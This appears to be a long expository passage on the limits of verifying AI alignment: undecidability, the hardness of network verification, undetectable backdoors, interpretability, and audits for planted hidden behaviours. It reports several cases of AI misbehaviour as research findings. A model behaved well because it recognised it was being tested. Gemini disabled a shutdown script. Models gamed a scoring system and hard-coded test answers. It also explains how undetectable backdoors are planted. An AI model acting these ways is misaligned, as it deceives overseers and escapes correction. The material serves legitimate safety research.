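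In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The property has to concern what the program does, not how it is written. (Anyone can check whether a program has fewer than 100 lines.) The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at the University of Cambridge, illustrated the proof in CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) with a program like this one:

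```
def program(input):
    program2(input)
    unsafe_function()
```

If `program2` only calculates and can't call the unsafe function, the whole program is unsafe exactly when `program2` stops. A perfect safety checker could therefore determine whether any given `program2` stops, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

The theorem applies to a checker that must handle every program. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that the boiler program turns the heating off above 20 degrees, or that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops does nothing else.

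Some individual programs are very hard to judge, however. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The safe stays closed only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. Another program could search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and open the safe if it found one. If those axioms are consistent, this program is harmless, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem they can't be used to prove it. A person could write either program in a few lines, so the difficulty doesn't come from training.

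### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applied this reasoning to AI and attracted wide press coverage after a journal published it in 2021. It assumes that a superintelligence would include every program that a universal computer can run, with inputs potentially as complex as the state of the world. Containing such a system would require predicting what arbitrary programs do, which Rice's theorem rules out.

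CSER replied that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. It pointed out that a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but that this hardly makes people unpredictable in principle.

The first part of this reply is somewhat outdated, because AI agents now routinely write and run their own programs. But a system can run arbitrary programs and still carry a guarantee. A web browser runs code from strangers' websites in a sandbox that gives the code no way to read the user's files, and its makers don't try to predict what the code will do. A proof that the sandbox works would cover every program that ever runs inside it. This approach helps much less when the danger lies in something the system is allowed to do, such as giving advice.

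### Machines that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) agree that nobody can check arbitrary AI systems. They propose building systems from components and operations that provably have the desired property, and combining these only in ways that preserve it. They also want every system to halt within a fixed number of steps.

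An ordinary neural network always halts because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic. If its input has L bits, someone could in principle run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and check each output, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a guarantee. But even 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, allow roughly 10³⁰¹ inputs, which is far too many to check.

An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), describes a more practical approach, in which a program called a judge examines each output and replaces any it rejects with one known to be acceptable. Suppose an image classifier should report the probability that a picture shows a cat, but sometimes outputs 1.3. A judge that changes anything above 1 to 1 and anything below 0 to 0 guarantees an output between 0 and 1, whatever the network's weights.

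This works because "between 0 and 1" is a specification. For alignment, somebody would have to write a judge that recognises every misaligned output, and the paper acknowledges this as the main practical difficulty. The paper offers a way to enforce a specification that people already have.

The guarantee can also break when a program calls the network in a loop, as AI agents do. The loop may never halt even though each call does, and a judge that approved every step separately has not approved the sequence. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that a ReLU network only four units wide can carry out any computation if its output is repeatedly fed back in as its input and its arithmetic is exact. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that stops the agent after a set number of steps. The agent's behaviour can then be checked in principle, though usually not in practice.

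### Why verifying a network is NP-complete

For a fixed network that runs once, the relevant obstacle is the time a proof takes. Deciding whether any input makes a ReLU network break its specification is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. An NP-complete problem is a problem in NP for which a fast method would give a fast method for all the others. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question.

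Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, explain why the problem is in NP. Once we guess which ReLU units are on, each unit either passes its input along or outputs 0. The network then becomes a set of linear formulas, and a standard method can quickly determine whether a suitable input exists.

To see why the problem is so hard, consider 3-SAT, an NP-complete puzzle. It asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Here is one way to turn the puzzle into a network. Let a, b and c be inputs between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and score the clause as

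1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

The score is 0 if a and b are false and c is true, and 1 for every other choice of true and false. Adding the scores of m clauses gives m if the choice satisfies them all. Unfortunately, setting every input to ½ also gives m, even if the puzzle has no solution. According to *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), early proofs of the result had flaws, including in-between solutions that matched no answer to the puzzle, although the result itself was right. The network above can be repaired by adding, for each input x,

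ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x)

This reaches its maximum of ½ only when x is 0 or 1. With n inputs, the network can output m + n/2 if and only if the puzzle has a solution. So a verifier that could quickly determine whether any network's output stays below a given number could also quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, for a very wide range of input regions.

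These worst-case results imply that, unless P equals NP, every verifier is slow on some networks, such as ones built to contain a hard puzzle. Training isn't meant to produce such networks, and verifiers already work well on some trained networks. But no one has proved that trained networks are easy to verify in general.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

NP-completeness doesn't establish exactly how slow the best method must be. For that, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), proposed in 1999, which held that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic published algorithms that refute it. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow gives the new exponent as roughly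 n log log n/√(log n), which is smaller than any fixed fraction of n for large enough n.

One claim that lost its support was about verifying neural networks. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and computes a linear formula in each, so one way to verify it is to check the regions one by one. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units can have up to about 8 × 10¹² regions for five inputs and 3.5 × 10⁴¹ for twenty. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that this brute-force method was "essentially optimal". The method may still be essentially optimal, because a conclusion can be true even if an assumption used to derive it is false, but the paper's argument no longer establishes that.

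Their paper's other results still hold: verification is NP-hard, and no method can run in time f(d) × Nᶜ, where d is the number of inputs, N is the size of the network's description and c is fixed. The second result assumes FPT ≠ W[1], which the refutation does not disprove. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, uses the same assumption to recover many older bounds for other problems. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, recover many more, with slightly smaller exponents, from a hypothesis proposed in 1990 that remains open.

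The refutation doesn't make verifiers faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The refutation also doesn't affect the proof of NP-completeness, which doesn't use ETH. A week later, Fortnow noted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that P versus NP was still unsolved.

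### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A tractable verifier finishes in time polynomial in the size of the system's description. A verifier can have any two of these properties. For example, one that approves every system is complete and tractable but not sound.

The first of the paper's two main theorems combines Rice's theorem with the NP-completeness of verification, and it holds within the limits already described. Agarwal accepts that only the NP-completeness part applies to deployed language models, because they have limited context and finite precision.

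The second theorem is about evidence. Agarwal illustrates it with a system that has one parameter, θ, and takes a number x between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they behave almost identically. Tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 give the same outputs for both. A sound verifier relying on these tests can't approve the misaligned system, so it has to reject the aligned one too. Agarwal concludes that a verifier which is sound and tractable can't be complete.

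But anyone who reads θ can tell whether it is above 0.05. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, yet the proof assumes it has only the outputs at the points it tests. The theorem therefore applies only to testers without access to the parameters.

Even a tester could do much better in this example by checking the output at x = 0.05. If it is 1, θ is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. If it is 0, the system is misaligned unless θ is exactly 0.05. In Agarwal's bound on how many aligned systems a tester must reject, the boundary between aligned and misaligned is chosen after the test points are fixed, as if the tester didn't know the specification, so the tester can't deliberately test at the boundary.

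The same gap undermines the claim that the two barriers are independent. Agarwal argues that the second would remain even if P equalled NP. But then a verifier could determine in polynomial time, from a ReLU network's weights and without testing it, whether the network meets any given linear specification over a bounded region.

Agarwal also trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, and tried to prove that its output was at least 0.5 throughout a square. Interval bound propagation succeeded for boxes covering up to 49% of the square and was inconclusive for those covering 64% or more. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the trilemma, but the proof failed mainly because the method gives loose bounds. The hidden units correspond to 32 lines, which divide the input plane into at most 529 regions, so a computer could check every region and either prove the property or find a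 counterexample.

The second theorem does apply to an outside auditor who can send prompts to a model but can't see its weights. The auditor can't prove from any finite set of answers how the model will behave on every other prompt, but random tests can bound how often it fails.

### Claims about general and self-modifying AI

Some papers define safety or generality so strictly that the two conflict. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) calls a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and an AGI if it can solve every problem that a person can provably solve. The proof uses a program much like `contrary`, which asks the AI whether the program will stop, then runs forever if the AI says yes and stops otherwise. A safe AI can't say yes, because the answer would be false, so the program stops. People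 who trust the AI can prove this, but the AI can't give that answer, so it isn't an AGI under this definition.

Panigrahy and Sharan's proof is valid, but the failure it demonstrates is that a truthful system won't answer a trick question about itself. They say the result doesn't apply to looser definitions, which may be good enough in practice.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) makes a broader claim. It assumes that an AGI can run any program and rewrite itself without restriction. It objects to the proposal by Melo and colleagues on the grounds that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite machines. That is true, but a developer usually needs a guarantee for one machine, and the paper accepts that a single finite machine can be checked in principle.

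For systems that rewrite themselves, Gumbau Mezquita proves that under some rules for self-modification, no algorithm can determine for every program whether the next rewrite will preserve safety. The paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. This doesn't follow, because some systems keep changing in ways we can prove things about. If a system's first version always outputs 1, its second always outputs 2, and so on, its behaviour never stops changing, but it is easy to prove that every version outputs a positive number. The same rewriting rule might ruin other programs in unpredictable ways, but that wouldn't matter to someone running this one. A developer who puts no limits on how a system rewrites itself still has a problem, because a proof about the current version may not apply to later ones.

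Pérez-Acle's paper, from November, defines its scope much more carefully. It considers a gatekeeper, software that decides whether an AI-written program may run, and assumes that programs have unlimited time and memory. Suppose a program must never open the safe. Watching it run will eventually reveal any violation, but no checkable set of rules can clear every program that complies. Any set of rules that fits in n bits and never clears a program that violates the requirement must fail to clear some compliant program about n bits long. If programs have a time limit, every case can be checked, but for some programs the check takes about as long as the limit.

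Pérez-Acle describes these as worst-case results and doesn't claim that gatekeeping is hopeless. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty came from programs built to exploit it rather than from typical ones. The paper also proves that a gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program correctly, provided it has a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. For example, it can turn away a safe program that nobody needs.

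### Undetectable backdoors

The results so far do not rule out guarantees for a developer who avoids difficult cases, but buyers of a trained network may not be able to avoid them. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone can trigger with a special input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that nobody can find efficiently.

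The first backdoor construction works for any model and uses a digital signature. Roughly, the model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce. Testers who can only run the model have essentially no chance of triggering the backdoor. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the part that checks signatures.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from people who have the weights and the training data. It works for certain methods that learn from randomly generated features. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses.

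If a fast verifier could certify that honestly trained networks of this kind have no such backdoor, and never certified a network that had one, anyone could use it to tell honest networks from backdoored ones, which contradicts the result. An honest network may therefore be safe even though no fast verifier can certify it. These networks look exactly like the product of an ordinary training method, unlike those in the NP-completeness proof.

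No one has proved that the second construction works for large language models, and neither construction is evidence that honest training produces such backdoors by accident. Like other proofs in cryptography, the proofs for both constructions depend on assumptions that could turn out to be false. A buyer can also defend against the second construction by choosing the random numbers and running the training themselves, if they can afford to.

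*Oblivious defense in ML models* (Goldwasser and three colleagues, 2025) studies how to remove backdoors without detecting them. In a simple case, suppose the correct answer f(x) is known to be a linear function with f(0) = 0. Then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. Instead of giving the model x, which may contain a trigger, a user can pick r at random, run the model on x + r and on r, and subtract the second output from the first. Both inputs look random, so a trigger in x is very unlikely to survive. This method needs a known regularity in the correct answers, which most uses of language models lack.

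An attacker may also have less control than these proofs assume. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes the backdoors in these proofs from those an attacker plants by slipping bad examples into someone else's training data.

### Choosing programs that are easy to prove things about

Rice's theorem also applies to programs people write, but a programmer who needs to prove something about a program can write it to avoid the hard cases. A loop that runs exactly ten times, with nothing inside that could run forever, obviously stops, while a loop that runs until it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture may never stop.

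Developers of trained systems can make similar choices before training begins. A network with no ReLU units or other nonlinearities computes a single linear formula, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that many questions about its outputs can then be answered quickly. Froese and colleagues show that input-convex networks, whose outputs can curve only upwards, are also easier to analyse in one respect, because one measure of how sharply their outputs can change can be calculated quickly. If the architecture enforces restrictions like these, gradient descent can't remove them.

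These restrictions greatly limit what a system can compute. A single linear formula can't compute "one or the other but not both", for example. Making a network smaller isn't enough to make verification tractable, since *Iterated Narrow Networks* shows that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks only four units wide.

When a proof fails, programmers can also find the line that caused the failure and rewrite it so that the program does the same job and the proof succeeds. Someone with a trained network can change the weights, but usually doesn't know which ones to change or what else the change will affect.

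## How much of a large trained network can researchers read?

Researchers can identify many of the concepts that a large language model represents, and can sometimes trace the steps between a prompt and the answer. This research is called mechanistic interpretability, and its aim is to explain how a network's weights and activations produce its outputs. Researchers have used it to find faults in commercial models, but even the best explanations leave out much of what the model computes.

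### Features and sparse dictionaries

Reading a network one neuron (a single unit) at a time, by noting what makes each one active, works badly in language models because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The likely reason is superposition, which means that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each concept a direction, which is a particular pattern of activity across many neurons. Researchers call these directions features.

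Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features:

Texas = (1, 0), French = (0, 1), rabbit = (1, 1)

The first neuron is active for both Texas and rabbits, so its activity alone is ambiguous. If the two activations are (0, 2), the only explanation is French at strength 2. If they are (3, 3), the explanation could be rabbit at strength 3, or Texas and French each at strength 3. Most passages involve very few of the concepts a model represents, so the explanation with fewer features is more likely to be right, though it would be wrong for a passage about French speakers in Texas.

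A sparse autoencoder, or sparse dictionary, makes this bet automatically and also learns the directions. It is a second network that researchers train on the activations h of the first. It computes a strength for each of a very large number of features, sets most of the strengths to zero, and adds up the rest to get a reconstruction, ĥ. A typical training objective is to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

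The first term penalises errors and the second penalises using many features, with λ setting the balance. The formula doesn't refer to meaning, so people or language models label each feature afterwards by looking at the passages that activate it most.

*Methodological disaster zone*, a critique on Stanford University's website, points out that the second term, the push for few features, always loses some information in practice. Even a dictionary with no error would not be the only possible one. A list of features is therefore a useful description of the network's activity, but it isn't a parts list like an engineer has for a pump.

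### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, investigated whether the model works out the state first or has memorised the answer.

They used a method from Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*. First they trained a stand-in for part of the model, with 30 million features in place of the original neurons. The stand-in doesn't replace attention, the operation that moves information between words, so they copied the model's attention patterns for each prompt. They also added a correction wherever the stand-in's activations differed from the original's. Then they calculated how strongly each feature affected later ones. A group of features or other components linked in this way is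 a circuit, and this one had three main steps:

1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that favour saying the name of a capital.
3. Both groups activate features that favour saying "Austin".

A shortcut operated alongside these steps, so the model seems to have used both reasoning and memory.

The circuit describes the stand-in, so the researchers tested it by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the labels are roughly right, because swapping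 arbitrary features would be very unlikely to produce California's capital.

Newer work has studied more capable models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They applied this to a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool. A circuit supported this. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the question, and they outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" that came from the tool's output.

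The method also helped trace a fault to its cause. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions indicated that the model was representing the user as a native speaker of that language well before it replied. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

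### What the explanations leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They wrote that even in those cases they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Because they copied the attention patterns from the model, their circuits also don't explain why it attended to one word and not another.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how much of an activation survives translation into words:

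fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ total variance)

The systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where always guessing the average activation scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1, so their reconstructions missed 20% to 40% of the variance. The descriptions also contained many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that did not appear in the text. Broad themes were more reliable, as were claims that recurred over several neighbouring words.

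Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) describes a way to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The method calculates how much a small change in an activation would affect the model's tendency to say each word later, averaged over a thousand prompts. When the researchers suppressed the representations they found, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. Most of the model's features lay outside this set. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, by an outside researcher whom Anthropic invited to comment, distinguishes between reading a model's variables and reading its algorithm. A method like this might reveal that a model has represented 7 while calculating (3 + 4) × 2, but it reveals little about how the model got 7. The reviewer also expected the method to miss some concepts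 and report others that weren't there.

Circuits can look more complete than they are. One of the best-studied circuits, in the early language model GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "Ann and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is "Ann". Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, kept the circuit's 26 attention heads and replaced the other heads' outputs with averages. The circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong.

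A high overall score can hide this problem because errors are rare. In a separate set of 26,000 prompts, the model made 225 errors, so a rule that always gave the right name would have matched it 99.1% of the time while reproducing none of them. When Zhang and colleagues restored 63 of the omitted components, the share of errors reproduced in that set rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, and agreement on the other prompts fell by less than half a percentage point. They found similar, though often smaller, gaps in some larger models. Part of the gap arises because errors tend to be close calls, which any approximation can easily reverse, but errors are what matter most to people who want to know whether a model is safe.

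Explaining a circuit also takes a lot of work. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that a person could often fully understand one of his team's circuits in a day, but those circuits came from small networks trained to be easy to read. AI agents may take over much of the labour. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues tested agents on 84 circuits with known answers and got useful explanations, although none of the four models was consistently the best.

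### Looking for planted misalignment

Researchers can test their tools by training a model to misbehave in secret and asking other people to find out how. In one such exercise in 2025, three of four teams discovered that the model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger test. It made 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading the model's activations. The tool used another AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue.

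On the easiest group of models, tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse dictionaries gave little benefit overall, but with them the investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 by chat alone. On the hardest group, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool added more than about two percentage points.

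Some of these failures were the investigator's fault. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The dictionary revealed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a more capable one might do better with the same tools.

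Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the same kind of model as the 2025 exercise. Its quirks included adding chocolate to recipes, because it had learned that the scoring system gave this higher scores. With natural-language descriptions of the model's activations, AI investigators could identify the motive behind the quirks without seeing any training data. Sparse dictionaries didn't reliably help. They contained a feature for chocolate in recipes, but nothing that connected the quirks to the scoring system.

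A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose one model in ten has one, and an audit detects it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden behaviour falls from 10% to about 4.5%. With a 22% detection rate, it falls only to about 8%. The real detection rate for a new model is unknown, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that emerge from ordinary training.

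### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Results like these have divided the field. "Ambitious" researchers want to reverse-engineer whole networks, while "pragmatic" ones want tools that solve particular problems. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's team, which Nanda leads, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was shifting its emphasis from the first goal to the second.

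The team was disappointed with its own and others' progress. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse dictionaries, whose reconstruction error showed "no signs of going away". It had also expected classifiers built on dictionary features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Switching off a component gave unclear results because other components could take over its function. The behaviours that mattered most for safety now involved long chains of reasoning and repeated tool use, which existing methods handled poorly.

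Simpler methods were doing well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's tests, largely because it recognised that they were tests. When Anthropic researchers suppressed this recognition, using the difference in activations between a single pair of contrasting prompts, its misalignment score rose to about 8%. Sparse dictionaries did no better. To find out why Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, DeepMind's team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its task first. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied.

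Gao replied that a fix may stop working without warning if nobody knows why it worked. He compared pragmatic methods to changing a program's settings at random until a bug disappears. He also argued that the ambitious approach can measure its progress, although every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures researchers have devised. Others objected that major scientific discoveries rarely come from people who insist on a practical result within a few years. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* asked what could replace the "actual guarantees about models" that full understanding might provide.

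Nanda, quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, sees no realistic way for interpretability to provide alignment guarantees. DeepMind's team makes a good case for using whatever works on today's models, but it doesn't claim to have shown that the ambitious approach must fail. This pragmatic approach can add a good deal to assurance, but it would need something more to produce a guarantee.

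### The unexplained remainder

A dictionary can explain nearly all of the variance in a network's activations and still omit the one feature that matters, because average reconstruction error barely reflects rare behaviour. Suppose the activations have a total variance of 1, and a backdoor adds 1 to them along its own direction on one input in 10,000. The backdoor contributes only about 0.0001 to the variance, so a dictionary that leaves it out could still explain 99.99%.

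An explanation also has to hold for inputs that nobody has examined. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, reworded sentences and compared the 20 strongest features before and after. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For a dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, replacing one word with a synonym reduced this overlap to 0.62 in the worst layer. Rewording the whole sentence reduced it to 0.33, equivalent to two lists of 20 sharing only ten features. Some of the change may come from the model itself rather than the dictionary, since even one-word replacements changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word 21% of the time.

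Ladner and Althoff then used a neural network verifier to bound how far a dictionary's reconstruction could be from GPT-2's real activations, for every input in a region around a sentence. Retraining the dictionary to make it easier to verify shrank the bound by about 90%. But only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proven to stay in the top 20 throughout the region. They had to treat each layer separately, because verifiers can't yet track such a region through the whole model.

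The hardest thing for researchers to establish is that they have missed nothing relevant. A commenter on Gao's essay argued that to answer even one question about a model with certainty, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in it that could invalidate the answer. The commenter thought this was impossible because a large model contains far more detail than a person can take in.

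However, researchers may not need to label such structure to rule it out. Suppose the part of a network they understand scores a safe action 3 points higher than a dangerous one, and they can prove that everything else changes this difference by at most 1 point. The network will then choose the safe action, whatever the rest is computing. Nobody has a useful bound of this kind for a whole large language model.

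## Can an explanation of a network be turned into a proof or a reliable estimate?

Understanding how a network works can make a proof about it much shorter. So far this has worked only for very small networks, because a proof has to allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation leaves out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit led by Paul Christiano, wants to replace proofs with estimates deduced from a network's weights. These would be less certain but might work for much larger networks.

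### Picking the largest of four numbers

A compact proof uses an understanding of how a network works to prove something about its performance in far fewer steps than checking every input would take. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to write such proofs for a small transformer that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. They trained 151 copies from different random starting weights, and on average the copies were right on 99.92% of inputs.

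There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove a network's accuracy by running it on all of them. This takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. To find something shorter, the researchers worked out what the networks do. Each one has a single attention layer, which divides its attention among the four numbers and copies them to the output in proportion. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.44. If the input is 20, 20, 20, 22, the share that goes to 22 is

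3.44² / (3.44² + 3) ≈ 80%

If the largest number were 21 instead, it would get only 53%.

Because the output depends on a weighted average, the researchers proved that a network that is right on certain simpler inputs is also right on mixtures of them. For example, to cover the input 5, 9, 30, 12, they checked inputs such as 5, 5, 30, 12 and 9, 9, 30, 12. An even shorter proof also uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number.

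| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, and only the bound that the proof can establish changes. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found the same trade-off throughout. For proofs of the same length, the bound was generally tighter when the explanation matched the network more closely.

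### How small errors add up

As with interval bounds, a proof loses accuracy when it treats related quantities separately. Suppose a score is the sum of A and B, which both depend on the same input y. When y = 1, A is 0 and B is between 9 and 11. When y = 2, A is 10 and B is between −1 and 1. The score is at least 9 in both cases, but a proof that adds the lowest value of each part gives a bound of 0 − 1 = −1. A better proof splits B into its average for each y, which is 10 or 0, and a remainder between −1 and 1. A plus the average is always 10, so the score is at least 9. This method raised the bound in the shortest proof from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

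The trick requires knowing what the parts have in common. Suppose instead that a network has 100 unexplained parts, each of which can shift a score by 0.1 points in either direction. If the shifts are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 0.1 × √100 = 1 point. But a proof has to cover the case where every shift goes the same way, for a total of 10 points. If the right answer leads by 5 points, the proof fails even though the network is almost certainly right.

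Gross and colleagues had this problem even in their tiny transformer. Its attention depends on a product of several matrices, and a simple approximation to that product was very accurate. But when they approximated the matrices one at a time, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the resulting proof was worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, which would make the problem much worse in networks with many layers.

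### Proofs from dictionaries and circuits

These proofs also took a lot of work by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to produce them automatically from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that uses one set of features for many layers at once. The proof tracks the gap between the network's real activations and the crosscoder's reconstruction:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + error added by the layer

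Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K is 2 for every layer, an error of 0.001 could grow to more than 1,000 after twenty layers. The researchers worked mainly with a model of 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. They got meaningful bounds for single layers of one kind, but not for the whole model.

Part of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty that encourages one feature to dominate each neuron. Keeping only the dominant feature preserved about 60% of a layer's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The penalty should make proofs easier, but a strong one made the reconstructions less accurate.

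Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a neural network verifier to prove that a circuit behaves like the network it came from. They join the two at a shared input, then use α,β-CROWN to prove that their outputs stay close for every input in a region. When they chose circuits by testing sample inputs, only 46.5% of the circuits for a CIFAR-10 classifier met this standard, and 9.5% of those for a network that helps steer taxiing aircraft. When they used the verifier to choose the circuits, all of them met it and were only slightly larger. But finding a circuit for the CIFAR-10 network took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second.

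This improves on circuits that match a network only on tested examples. As is usual in verification, it covers only small vision networks and the neighbourhoods of particular pictures. A circuit can also match the network perfectly when both are wrong, and a person still has to work out what the circuit computes.

### Estimating without proving

Mathematicians often make good estimates that they can't prove. Near one million, about 1 in 14 whole numbers is prime. If the primality of n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime in about 1 in 190 cases. They are not independent, because n + 2 is odd whenever n is. Correcting for this and similar effects raises the estimate to about 1 in 145. The same method predicts 8,248 such pairs below a million, and there are actually 8,169, though nobody has proved that there are infinitely many pairs.

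ARC, which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, wants to reason about neural networks in this way. A mechanistic estimate predicts a network's behaviour by deduction from its structure, not by running it on samples. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains why this could help with rare catastrophes. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability that all three hold is 10⁻¹⁸. It would take about 10¹⁸ random samples to see the catastrophe once, but only a few million to estimate the three probabilities separately.

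Rare failures matter because they may become common. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that, like the one Arvan imagined, behaves well until a certain date. Signs of that date might almost never appear in training but would be everywhere once it arrived.

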